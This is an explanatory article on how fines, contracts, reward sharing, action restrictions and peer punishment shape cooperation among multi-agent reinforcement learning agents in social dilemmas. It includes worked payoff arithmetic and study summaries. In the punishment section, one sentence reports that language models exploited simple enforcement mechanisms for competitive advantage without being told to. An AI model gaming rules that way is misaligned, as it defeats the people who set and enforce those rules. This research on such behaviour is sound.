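# How governance mechanisms shape cooperation learned by multi-agent reinforcement learning agents

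## Learning agents, social dilemmas and governance

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is the branch of machine learning in which several agents in a shared environment learn from rewards by trial and error. The agents might be pricing programs in one market, robots in one warehouse, or characters picking apples in a simulated orchard. Each adjusts its policy, the rule (usually a set of probabilities) by which it chooses actions, to increase its own reward. If their rewards conflict, the agents often learn to exploit one another. Researchers mostly study this in social dilemmas, where each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate.

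Human societies handle social dilemmas with laws, fines, contracts and reputations, and MARL researchers have built simple versions of all of these. A governance mechanism is a rule, sanction, contract or shared signal that changes the agents' options, payoffs or information but not their learning method. Whether it works depends partly on incentives, which a designer can calculate in advance, and partly on how the agents learn, which is much harder to predict.

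### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known social dilemma has two agents and two actions. Each entry below is the reward to the agent whose choice is on the left.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns an agent a higher reward whatever its partner does, 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. It also produces the lowest welfare, which is the total reward of all agents minus the costs of governance. Welfare is 2 under mutual defection and 6 under mutual cooperation.

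The payoffs in the table create two temptations to defect, which *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) calls greed and fear. Greed is the temptation to exploit a cooperator, which earns 5 instead of 3. Fear is the temptation to avoid cooperating alone, because defecting against a defector earns 1 instead of 0. Other dilemmas have only one of the two.

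### One step of learning

A learning agent usually starts without the table. It acts, receives a reward, and adjusts. In Q-learning, a classic method, the agent keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward of each action and favours the action with the highest estimate. After each round it corrects the estimate for the action it has just taken:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × highest current estimate − old estimate)

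The learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ sets how much future reward counts compared with immediate reward.

Suppose an agent with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.8 currently values cooperation at 6 and defection at 7. It defects, its partner cooperates, and the agent receives 5. This outcome suggests that defection is worth 5 + 0.8 × 7 = 10.6, which is 3.6 above the old estimate. The agent raises its estimate by a tenth of that difference, to 7.36. Its estimate for cooperation stays at 6 because it did not cooperate and so has no new evidence about that action.

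The agent also has to explore, or it would never discover that a neglected action had become the better one. Under the ε-greedy rule, it picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of an action rises smoothly with its estimate, and a "temperature" sets how much differences between estimates matter. At temperature 1, the update after one successful defection against a cooperator lowers the probability that the agent above cooperates from 27% to 20%.

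In richer environments the agent keeps separate estimates for each state. A state is whatever the agent can perceive before acting, such as its partner's last move or how much fish is left. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) point out in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that an agent with too little information cannot respond to its surroundings, while too much can exceed its capacity to learn. Large environments need a neural network instead of a table of estimates, and some methods adjust the action probabilities directly, but the agent still acts, receives a reward and adjusts.

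### Why the target moves

The simplest way to train several agents is independent learning, in which each agent learns from its own experience and treats the others as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, sets out exactly when this is sound. If all the other agents keep their policies fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem, and the best policy in that problem is its best response to the others. Q-learning is guaranteed to converge on such problems, meaning that further training eventually stops changing the policy appreciably. If the other agents are also learning, their policies are not fixed and the guarantee no longer applies, however carefully the algorithm is programmed.

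*Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) shows how far the target can move, using the payoff table above and a discount factor of 0.8. If agent 2 almost always defects, agent 1 earns 0 now by cooperating or 1 by defecting, plus later rewards worth 4 after discounting, so its correct estimates are 4 for cooperation and 5 for defection. At temperature 1, an agent with these estimates cooperates 27% of the time. Against such a partner, agent 2's correct estimates are about 9.1 for cooperation and 10.4 for defection. The payoff table is the same for both agents, but each action is worth roughly twice as much to agent 2 because its partner cooperates more often. When either agent's policy shifts, the other's estimates become out of date.

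These estimates also go out of date unevenly. An agent that mostly defects updates its estimate for defection constantly but its estimate for cooperation only rarely, so the latter can stay wrong for thousands of rounds. In simulations by Goll and colleagues, agents that ignored the future (γ = 0) settled into cooperating about 23% of the time each, because of exploration. At γ = 0.8, the two agents ended up oscillating permanently, taking turns being the more cooperative one.

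Independent learning is still popular because it is simple, scales to many agents, and doesn't require access to other agents' internal workings. It is also a reasonable model of agents that different companies have trained and released into the same market.

### Other dilemmas

The stag hunt removes greed as a reason to defect but keeps fear. In the version Leibo and colleagues use, two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 1 each, a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting against a cooperator lowers a player's payoff from 4 to 3, and cooperating with a defector lowers it from 1 to 0, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

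The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each of k agents can contribute an amount c to a common pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor r, between 1 and k, and split equally among all agents, whether or not they contributed. With four agents, a contribution of 1 and a factor of 2, each contribution returns only 0.5 to the agent who made it. If all four contribute, each nets 1, but an agent that contributes nothing while the other three contribute nets 1.5.

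In a common-pool resource game, agents harvest from a stock that regrows, like a fishery or a pasture. Defection means taking too much, rather than giving too little as in the public goods game. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) uses such a game, in which aggressive harvesting benefits an individual in the short term but reduces what the whole group can collect later.

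A single choice between "cooperate" and "defect" describes overfishing poorly, because an agent overfishes over many steps and no single catch counts as overfishing. Leibo and colleagues introduced the sequential social dilemma in 2017 to model behavior that unfolds in this way. In their Gathering game, two agents collect apples worth 1 each, and the apples grow back after a delay. Either agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward and is useful only because it leaves more apples for the shooter. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey animal, and both earn more if they are close together at the capture.

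To decide whether such a game is a social dilemma, the researchers classed whole policies as cooperative or defecting by some measured behaviour, such as how often an agent fires its beam. They then played the two classes against each other and entered the average rewards in a two-by-two table. The game is a social dilemma if mutual cooperation yields a higher average reward than mutual defection, cooperating alone or taking turns at exploitation, and if greed or fear (or both) gives agents a motive to defect. Most of the Gathering set-ups that met these conditions were Prisoner's Dilemmas. After 40 million steps of training, agents had become highly aggressive in set-ups with few apples or long removals after a hit, but not in those with more apples.

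Giving the agents larger neural networks led to more defection in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, an effect that the two-by-two table misses. Leibo and colleagues suggest that this is because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, whereas hunting in a pair is harder to learn than hunting alone. Anyone designing a rule should therefore consider how difficult a behaviour is to learn as well as its payoff, since both affect whether agents adopt it. Unexpectedly, agents that gave more weight to future reward defected more readily in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because the benefit of knocking out a rival comes only later. Patience helps cooperation when future outcomes depend on having cooperated, and a governance mechanism can create that dependence.

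Researchers have since built many more environments like these. *SocialJax* (2025) collects nine of them in versions that run quickly on graphics processors, which matters because training in these games takes many steps.

### What a governance mechanism changes

A governance mechanism can change what agents are able to do. A designer could disable the beam in Gathering, cap each agent's catch in a fishery, or add an option, such as letting a mediator act for every agent that signs up.

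Other mechanisms change the payoffs but not the available actions. A sanction lowers an agent's payoff because of what it did or appeared to do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a fine of 3 on every defection reduces the defector's payoff from 5 to 2 if the partner cooperates and from 1 to −2 if the partner defects, so cooperating yields more whatever the partner does. Subsidies, and contracts under which one agent pays another for cooperating, instead raise the cooperator's payoff.

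A mechanism can also work through information alone. Reputation is a record of an agent's past conduct that others can use when choosing how to treat it. It leaves the payoff table unchanged but lets future partners withhold cooperation from a known defector, so an agent that earns 5 by defecting today may earn a run of 1s afterwards. This deters a learning agent only if its estimates reflect those later losses, which requires a high enough discount factor and partners that use the record.

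In practice, these categories overlap. For example, letting agents fine each other both adds an action and changes payoffs. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for language models in social dilemmas, instead groups its mechanisms into repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts, but each of these also works by changing agents' options, their payoffs or what they know about each other.

Another approach builds concern for others into an agent's own reward. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) gave agents an internal penalty for earning either more or less than their neighbours. In a game where a river must be cleared of waste before anyone can harvest, groups of five agents penalised for earning more than others achieved a high collective return, with two of them doing most of the cleaning. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated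 Games* (2026) describes several other remedies that alter the learner, for instance by having it anticipate how its opponents will learn.

In a single Q-learning update, a fine of 3 and an inner aversion worth 3 reduce the reward by the same amount. They differ in who controls them. The fine applies to any agent that enters the environment, whereas the aversion exists only in agents whose developers chose to install it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, doubt that changing agents' objectives, or requiring a common learning algorithm, will help much when self-interested parties build their agents independently. Governance requires less of those parties, although somebody still has to observe conduct and enforce the rule.

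### From equilibrium to learned behaviour

Game theory can often establish that a mechanism makes cooperation an equilibrium. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) proved a stronger result for formal contracts. If the agents can observe the full state and have a rich enough set of contracts to choose from, every subgame-perfect equilibrium (one in which each agent's plan remains a best response at every point in the game) maximises welfare. The proof doesn't establish whether learning agents will reach such an equilibrium or stay there. When the researchers trained agents with contracts, they ran into practical problems and had to devise a special training method to get good results.

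Only experiments that train agents under a governance rule directly test how the rule affects learned cooperation. Others use scripted agents, which follow fixed strategies. A learner facing scripted partners has a stationary problem, the kind for which Q-learning's guarantee holds, so its success is weak evidence of what would happen in a population where every agent is learning. A third group, which includes *CoopEval*, describes the rule to language models in a prompt and records their choices. These experiments test how a model reasons about a rule, since rewards from the game don't change the model.

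Learning agents can struggle to find a good equilibrium even when their interests don't conflict. Garrido-Merchán describes a game in which two agents always receive the same reward. If both choose action A they get 10, if both choose B they get 6, and if both choose C they get 4. Pairing A with B gives −20, and every other mismatch gives 0. Early in training, when a partner is still choosing at random, A yields −3.3 on average, B yields −4.7 and C yields 1.3. Both agents therefore learn to prefer C and settle for a reward of 4 when 10 was available. Similarly, a governance rule can create a good equilibrium that learners fail to reach.

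Small differences in how agents learn can matter as much as payoffs. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, a population of selfish learners playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma converged to unconditional defection when all had the same learning rate. When the rates varied across the population but the rules of the game stayed the same, the learners arrived at generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and sometimes forgives defection, and their payoffs stayed close to the best possible.

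Agents can also cooperate because they have explored too little. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, studied a one-shot game in which an agent pays c to give its partner a larger benefit b. Mutual defection is the only true equilibrium. Yet ε-greedy Q-learners that begin with optimistic estimates can stay near a high rate of cooperation if their exploration rate ε is below 1 − √(c/b), which is 0.5 when the benefit is four times the cost. With more exploration, they correct their estimates and the effect disappears. A designer who sees agents cooperating under a new rule should therefore check whether they would have cooperated without it. Short simulations can also mislead, since one cooperative phase in the simulations by Goll and colleagues lasted about two million steps before it broke down.

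Agents that never stop exploring may not settle on one strategy. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) studied pairs of Q-learners that remember the previous round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and explore at a constant rate. The pairs kept moving between cooperative and defecting strategies, so the researchers measured the share of time spent in each. They could predict fairly well which would dominate by comparing the gap between the agents' value estimates for the best action and the alternative at each equilibrium. The wider the gap, the more unlucky rounds it takes to reverse it. A rule that makes cooperation only slightly better than defection may therefore satisfy the equilibrium condition and still fail to keep the agents cooperating.

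## Calculating what a rule must change

Before training, a designer can write out the payoffs under the rule and check, for each action the partner might take, whether an agent still gains by defecting. This takes minutes and identifies rules that could produce cooperation only by accident.

### An expected fine

Suppose an authority monitors a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, and fines any agent it catches defecting. The incentive depends on the expected fine F, which is the size of the fine times the chance of detection. A fine of 10 gives F = 2.5 if the authority catches one defection in four, and so does a fine of 2.5 if it catches every defection.

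| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 5 − F | 1 − F |

The fine F reduces both temptations to defect, greed to 2 − F and fear to 1 − F. If F is above 2, both are gone and cooperation is the best choice whatever the partner does. If F is below 1, both remain and defection still dominates, so the agents behave as before but also pay fines.

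When the expected fine F is between 1 and 2, it removes fear but not greed, so each agent does best by doing the opposite of its partner. In two equilibria, one agent cooperates and the other defects. In a third, both agents randomise. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns (5 − F)p + (1 − F)(1 − p), which simplifies to 4p + 1 − F. The two are equal when p = F − 1, so an expected fine of 1.5 gives 50% cooperation. In a large population that pairs up at random, F − 1 is also the share of cooperators at which both actions earn the same on average.

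A weak fine can leave agents worse off than no fine. In the mixed equilibrium each agent earns 3(F − 1), which is 0.6 at F = 1.2, whereas two defectors with no rule earn 1 each. The agents earn more with the fine only when F exceeds 4/3. This loss arises because no agent receives the fines. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) instead analyses payments from one party to another, which can change behaviour in the same way but cancel out when everyone's rewards are added up.

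All of this assumes that the authority never fines a cooperator by mistake, since wrongful fines make cooperation less attractive too.

### Penalties that rise with each offence

Graduated sanctions start low and increase for repeat offenders. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom counted them among the features of communities that successfully manage a shared resource. Harré (2025) works through an example in *From Firms to Computation* where the payoffs are years in jail, so lower is better. If both agents cooperate, each serves 1 year, and if both defect, each serves 2. If only one defects, it serves none and its partner serves 3. Defecting therefore saves an agent one year whatever its partner does.

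The rule adds λk years to the sentence for a defection, where k is the number of times the agent has defected before and λ sets the severity. Defection is no longer worthwhile once λk exceeds 1. With λ = 0.4, the first four defections add 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 years, so only the first three are worthwhile.

Harré suggests that agents that look ahead will avoid building up a record even while the penalties are light. The arithmetic alone doesn't support this. With λ = 0.4, an agent can save 1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.8 years by committing three lightly punished offences and stopping before the higher penalties apply. Foresight gives it no reason to hold back unless its record also affects how partners treat it. Harré also proposes letting old offences fade, so that an occasional lapse doesn't count forever, but this would let a patient agent commit lightly punished offences again.

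Penalties that rise with each offence are also difficult to learn. If an agent cannot observe its own offence count, it forms a single estimate of the value of defecting, which combines the lightly penalised early offences with the heavily penalised later ones. If it can observe the count, it forms a separate estimate for each count. However, unless past offences fade from the count, the agent defects only once at each count, so it can learn the penalty for a fourth offence only if training resets the count many times. Harré's example is a calculation with no trained agents.

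### Contracts with side payments

A contract can replace the authority's fine with a payment that the agents agree on in advance. In the version Christoffersen and colleagues introduced in 2022, one agent proposes a schedule of transfers, which can depend on the state and on everyone's actions, and any other agent can veto it. If all accept, the transfers happen automatically, so an agent can still defect but cannot avoid any transfer the contract requires when it does.

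One example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each agent −1, mutual defection gives each −2, and a lone defector gets 0 while its partner gets −3. Under the contract, a defector pays its partner 1.5. Greed and fear are both worth 1, so the payment exceeds each of them and cooperation becomes the best choice. Signing is also worthwhile, because an agent can expect −1 if it signs and −2 if it refuses.

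The same contract would be too weak for the standard matrix, where greed is worth 2. A transfer of 1.5 in that matrix leads to 50% cooperation in the mixed equilibrium, as the fine does. But the transfer goes to the other agent, so the two agents earn a total of 4.5, compared with 3 under the fine.

The commitment in a contract is essential. Christoffersen and colleagues also tested gifting, in which agents can give each other reward at any time without committing to do so. Gifting cannot change a game's Nash equilibria, and in their Prisoner's Dilemma and public goods experiments, agents with gifting did far worse than agents with contracts.

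In larger games the researchers limited each contract to a single number. In Cleanup, the game with the polluted river, this number was how much the other agents jointly paid an agent for each piece of waste it removed, up to 0.2. Standard deep reinforcement learning handled contracts well in the simple games but did poorly in Cleanup with four or eight agents. This is probably because agents have not yet learned how to respond to a contract early in training, so the proposer misjudges what each contract is worth and settles on a bad one. To fix this, the researchers first trained the agents under randomly drawn contracts, then froze that behaviour and trained only the proposing and accepting. In the complex games this nearly always did at least as well as a single controller trained to run all the agents, but in the public goods game it did worse than the standard method.

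Every subgame-perfect equilibrium is guaranteed to maximise welfare only if a single agent can propose contracts. If two or more agents can, some equilibria are suboptimal. A single proposer also keeps the entire gain, because it only has to offer the others what they would have earned without a contract.

Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead let an outside payer learn which payments to offer. They tested this in the Coin Game, where two agents pick up coins and each values its own colour five times as much as the other's. After training the payer, they trained new selfish agents under its payments. Welfare came close to the optimum, and the payments amounted to just over 30% of it. A simpler scheme that spent the same budget as a flat proportion achieved much less, because it overpaid in some situations and underpaid in others. *Commitment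 To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) had language models negotiate their own terms, whereas the earlier learning agents could only bargain over a number in a fixed contract.

These contracts are enforced automatically, but many real agreements are not. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) models agreements that the parties can break and an institution with a limited budget for incentives. Rewarding parties that kept their agreements produced more coordination than punishing those that broke them, at every budget tested. The agents copy successful neighbours instead of learning from their own rewards, so the result may not carry over to MARL.

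### Sharing a fixed part of every reward

Contracts that name specific actions become hard to write when there are many states and actions. A simpler agreement has every agent give away a fixed fraction of its reward. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) shows how to find the largest fraction s of their reward that agents can keep while still preferring to cooperate.

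In the standard matrix, a lone defector keeps 5s but would have received 3 by cooperating, so s must be below 0.6. A lone cooperator receives 5(1 − s) from its partner but would have received 1 by defecting, so s must also be below 0.8. The first condition is stricter, so each agent has to hand over more than 40% of its reward.

A game like Cleanup has no such table, so the same group estimated the figure by training agents (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025, *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*). They first trained seven agents without any sharing, then increased the shared fraction of reward step by step until welfare stopped improving. The most an agent could keep of its own reward was between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest, where a patch of apples never regrows once it is fully harvested, and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Cleanup. An agent that keeps 0.29 still values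 its own apple about two and a half times as much as any one other agent's. In a recorded Cleanup run, one agent cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so its reward came from its share of the others' apples.

These thresholds depend partly on what the agents have already learned. Agents that had practised alone, and so had not learned to exploit others, needed slightly less sharing to reach cooperation but took longer to get there. The published figures are for the harder case, in which agents have already learned to act selfishly.

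### Taking an option away

A designer can also forbid the harmful action. Oesterle (2024) studies this approach in *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems* and illustrates it with Braess's paradox, in which closing a road speeds up traffic.

Suppose 4,000 drivers can choose between two routes to the same city. Each route has a wide stretch that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow stretch that takes N/100 minutes when N drivers use it. The narrow stretch comes first on one route and last on the other. The drivers split evenly, and everyone needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Now add a link that takes no time to cross and lets a driver take both narrow stretches and skip both wide ones. A narrow stretch can never take more than 40 minutes, so every driver prefers it to the 45-minute alternative. All 4,000 use the link, and the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Closing the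 link brings the trip back to 65 minutes.

A toll could achieve the same result. When nobody else uses the link, it saves a driver 25 minutes, so the toll would have to be worth at least that much to every driver. Setting it requires knowing how drivers value their time in money, which may vary widely. Oesterle extends this objection to fines and rewards in general, because they depend on agents responding to them in comparable ways and on an authority that always has the means to increase them. A restriction requires neither condition, nor access to the agents' policies.

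Restricting actions does require an authority that can make an action impossible and knows when to do so. When only 1,000 drivers are on the road, the trip takes 20 minutes with the link open and 50 with it closed. Closing it helps only when there are more than 3,000 drivers. Oesterle therefore considers restrictions that respond to the current state of the system, and favours the mildest one that achieves the goal, partly because agents usually know their own aims better than the authority does. The thesis reports significant welfare gains over unrestricted systems, but offers methods only for special cases, because finding the best restrictions in general is probably intractable.

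Agents might also give up options voluntarily, which is known as disarmament. Willis and colleagues (2023) discuss earlier work on disarmament and note that it cannot resolve every social dilemma.

### When agents value the future

If agents meet repeatedly, a rule doesn't have to cancel the whole gain from defecting, because defecting can also lose an agent later cooperation. Geng and colleagues derived the conditions for this in their game with a cost c and a benefit b. They proved that a set of policies is stable under learning if, in every situation an agent can perceive, the prescribed action yields strictly more discounted future reward than any alternative. This holds for ε-greedy Q-learning and for actor–critic methods, which use value estimates to adjust action probabilities directly.

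The table gives the resulting minimum for the discount factor γ, with figures for a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5.

| What a defector stands to lose | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Its partner's cooperation, permanently ("grim trigger") | γ > c/b | γ > 0.20 |
| Its partner's cooperation, for one round ("win-stay, lose-shift") | γ > c/(b − c) | γ > 0.25 |
| Its reputation, which partners see with probability q | γq > c/b | γ > 0.22 if q = 0.9 |
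| A good environment, in which the benefit is b₁ and not b₂ | γ > c/(b₁ − b₂) | γ > 0.33 if b₂ = 2 |

Win-stay, lose-shift means cooperating if both agents made the same choice last round and defecting otherwise. Its condition comes from comparing payoffs over two rounds. Cooperating in both is worth (b − c)(1 + γ). An agent that defects gets b in the first round and nothing in the second, when both defect, and then cooperation resumes. Cooperating is better if (b − c)(1 + γ) > b, which rearranges to the condition in the table. Grim trigger can in theory work with less patient agents, but a single exploratory defection ends cooperation, and grim trigger becomes unstable when γ is large and exploration is rare. In simulations that began with every agent defecting, the agents learned win-stay, lose-shift.

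The results depend on the payoffs. In the standard matrix, two rounds of cooperation are worth 3 + 3γ, and defecting once is worth 5 + γ. Cooperation is worth more only if γ is above 1, which is impossible, so win-stay, lose-shift cannot sustain cooperation however patient the agents are. If every defection carries an expected fine of F, including those in the round of mutual defection, the requirement becomes γ > (2 − F)/(2 + F). With F = 0.5, that is γ > 0.6. A fine of 0.5 would not deter defection in a single round, but it could be enough for agents that remember the previous round and have a discount factor of 0.8. Geng and colleagues leave punishment to future work, so this combination still needs to be tested in training.

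In the model in the last row of the table, any defection moves the pair into a state where cooperation produces less, and only mutual cooperation restores the better state. A designer could create the same incentive with a bonus that a group loses after any defection and regains when everyone cooperates. This incentive works less well in large groups. In a public goods version, where each defector raises the risk of decline, cooperation is stable only if the group size is below r₁ + γ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the multipliers in the good and bad states. With multipliers of 2.8 and 1.2 and very patient agents, cooperation is stable in groups of up to four.

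### Stable outcomes that learners miss

These calculations show which outcomes are stable, but not which ones learners will reach. This limitation matters most when the rule leaves a bad outcome stable alongside a good one.

Suppose the designer of the standard matrix pays each agent a bonus of 2.5 whenever both cooperate. Cooperating with a cooperator now earns 5.5, more than the 5 from defecting, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. But cooperating with a defector still earns 0, less than the 1 from defecting. The bonus removes greed but not fear, so the game becomes a stag hunt. Ivanov and colleagues discuss a similar example and see no reason to expect independent learners to end up cooperating. If the designer also promises a lone cooperator a bonus of more than 1, cooperation becomes the best choice whatever the other agent does. If the rule works, no agent cooperates alone, so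 the designer never pays this second bonus.

Even then, payments barely large enough to change an agent's best choice may be too small for learners with imperfect estimates. In a smaller version of the Coin Game, the new agents fell short of optimal welfare under the payments that Ivanov and colleagues had computed, and reached it only after the researchers raised the payments by 10% of total welfare.

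Chance can also determine which equilibrium agents reach. In the repeated game that Geng and colleagues simulated, permanent defection was stable, but the agents escaped it because they updated their estimates from small random samples of play. In a stag hunt, agents that learned from larger samples had more accurate information but kept defecting.

An agent sometimes fails to learn a better policy even when its own payoffs favour it. The 2025 study by Willis and colleagues included a game in which five agents eat mushrooms. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 2, split equally among all five. Eating either kind makes more of the same colour grow. The researchers expected a social dilemma, but found that even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green, because the others then eat the green mushrooms that grow back and it gets a share of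 the reward. Agents that trained together from the start ate almost only red mushrooms. They learned to eat green only when training began with a single agent, which keeps the full 2, and the researchers added the others one at a time.

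## Letting agents punish and reward each other

The fines and contracts described so far need either an authority or software that carries out the transfers automatically. Some systems have neither. In a peer-to-peer network, for example, the agents may have no one they all trust to punish rule-breaking, so they have to enforce the rules themselves.

Punishment usually means that an agent gives up some of its own reward to reduce another agent's. Under direct punishment, an agent punishes the partner it has just played with. Under third-party punishment, an outsider judges the interaction and punishes. *Internal vs. External* (2026), which compares ways of designing rules for multi-agent systems, describes a typical case in which the punisher loses 1 unit of reward and the target loses 3. Designers also have to decide whether agents may punish cooperators. Many studies allow agents to punish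 only defectors, which probably makes punishment look more useful than it is.

### Who pays for punishment

In the four-agent public goods game from earlier, a lone defector nets 1.5 and the three contributors net 0.5 each. If one contributor punishes the defector, giving up 1 to take away 3, the defector drops to −1.5 and the punisher to −0.5, while the other two contributors keep their 0.5 each. Welfare in that round falls from 3 to −1.

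If the defector contributes from then on, the other three each gain 0.5 a round. The punisher recovers its cost in two rounds, but it would have done better if another contributor had punished instead. This incentive to leave punishment to others is called the second-order free-rider problem. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) models punishers as cooperators that incur an extra cost for each defector in their group, so they earn less than the other cooperators as long as any defectors remain.

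The problem is probably worse for learning agents. Punishing lowers the punisher's own reward immediately, but a single penalty only slightly changes the defector's estimate of the value of defecting. It may take dozens of punishments to change the defector's behaviour, and by then the punisher may have learned to stop punishing.

One remedy is to punish agents that fail to punish, but then someone must also punish those who fail to do that, and so on indefinitely. A designer could also reward punishers, or hope that agents will punish to earn a good reputation. *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026), a training method for agents on a grid, avoids the problem by penalising defectors without reducing cooperators' payoffs. Agents that write their own rules also seem to prefer penalties they don't have to impose on each other. In 30 runs of *Internal vs. External* where agents agreed on rules through discussion,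 they proposed many penalties, but always for an overseer or the system itself to impose.

### Punishing cooperators

Punishment encourages cooperation only if defectors receive more of it than cooperators. If defectors face a penalty of p with probability q₁ and cooperators face it with probability q₂, the expected gain from defecting falls by p(q₁ − q₂). In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma matrix, the gain from defecting against a cooperator is 2, so a penalty of 3 outweighs it only if q₁ − q₂ is more than two thirds. If agents punish defectors and cooperators equally often, everyone loses reward and nobody has a new reason to cooperate.

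Agents can punish cooperators, which is known as unjust or antisocial punishment, by mistake while they are still learning or to hold back a rival. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) reviews models of a public goods game that agents can opt out of, and reports that allowing antisocial punishment returns cooperation to about the level without any punishment. The agents in these models evolve rather than learn by reinforcement. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found similar behavior in language models, which exploited simple enforcement mechanisms for competitive advantage without being trained or instructed to do so.

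### What agents learn when they can punish anyone

In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) let agents learn whom to punish. Each population had five agents, which played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and learned by Q-learning. Each agent had separate neural networks for playing, punishing and, in some populations, choosing a partner.

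At the start of an episode, each agent either received a random partner or chose one by reputation. The pair then played ten rounds, with a chance to punish after each. Under direct punishment, the two players could punish each other. Under third-party punishment, two randomly drawn outsiders could each punish one of the players. The researchers tested direct punishment, third-party punishment and both together, each with and without partner selection, and trained each combination 20 times for 2,000 episodes.

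An agent that punished another lost 10, and its target lost 3. The punisher received a bonus only if the target had defected. This bonus was 7 in one version and 12 in the other, so punishing a defector led to a net loss of 3 or a net gain of 2. Each agent's reputation was a running score that everyone could see. Cooperating added 1 and defecting subtracted 1, while punishing a defector added 2 and punishing a cooperator subtracted 3.

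With the smaller bonus, every population ended up defecting and none learned to punish. Partner selection made no difference, although in theory agents might have punished defectors to become more attractive partners. With the larger bonus, all the populations learned to cooperate. The agents therefore didn't solve the second-order free-rider problem themselves, since they learned to punish only when the environment rewarded it enough. The defector lost only 3 units, so in a real system someone else would have to provide most of the 12-unit bonus.

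The other results come from populations with the larger bonus.

| | Direct | Third-party | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Final cooperation** | Lowest | Higher | Highest |
| **Speed of learning to cooperate** | Slowest | Fast | Fastest |
| **Punishment of cooperators at the end** | Almost none | Some | Some |
| **Final total reward** | Highest | Middle | Lowest |

With direct punishment, agents initially punished often and frequently targeted cooperators, so there was little reason to cooperate. From about episode 140, they began to learn that punishing defectors was worthwhile, and they had many chances to learn this because defectors were common. Cooperation rose sharply around episode 350. By episode 475, these populations punished less than any others, because their agents had learned to leave cooperators alone and few defectors remained. Less punishment also meant less pressure on the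 remaining defectors, and with partner selection about 10% of agents kept defecting.

Third-party punishers were better at targeting defectors early on, so cooperation spread quickly. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that this left too few defectors for every agent to learn who was worth punishing. Some agents kept punishing cooperators, which lowered both agents' rewards. When agents had both kinds of punishment, they learned to punish defectors within the first 100 episodes but also had twice as many opportunities to punish cooperators.

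Partner selection slightly raised cooperation under direct punishment and seemed to make it more stable. Without selection, populations with direct punishment went through small cycles in which cooperation rose, punishment fell and free-riding returned. Under third-party punishment, selection slowed learning a little. Under both kinds of punishment, agents defected when they could see a target's reputation while deciding whether to punish, perhaps because the reputation distracted them from what the target had just done. Populations of up to 30 agents behaved much like those of five.

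These experiments make punishment easier than it would often be in practice. Reputations are always accurate, and the environment defines which punishments are just, whereas real agents might have to work that out by watching whom others punish.

### Choosing a goal before a mechanism

The best mechanism in these experiments depends on the designer's goal. Giving agents both kinds of punishment is best for maximizing cooperation, while direct punishment with partner selection is best for maximizing total reward, even though agents cooperate less. Third-party punishment might be better for a system that will train only briefly, since it produced the highest total reward until about episode 412.

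Designers should therefore decide which outcome they want before they compare mechanisms. Otherwise they may report cooperation rates, because these are easy to measure, and end up with a system in which agents cooperate almost all the time but lose much of the benefit to punishment.

The ranking by total reward also depends on whether the bonus for punishing defectors counts toward the total. When it does, punishing a defector gains the punisher 2 and loses the target 3, so the total falls by 1. Punishing a cooperator earns no bonus and lowers the total by 13. If the designer provides the bonus and it is subtracted from the total, every punishment lowers the total by 13. Direct punishment might then lose some of its lead, since nearly all the punishments in those populations earned the bonus.

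### Abrupt shifts in cooperation

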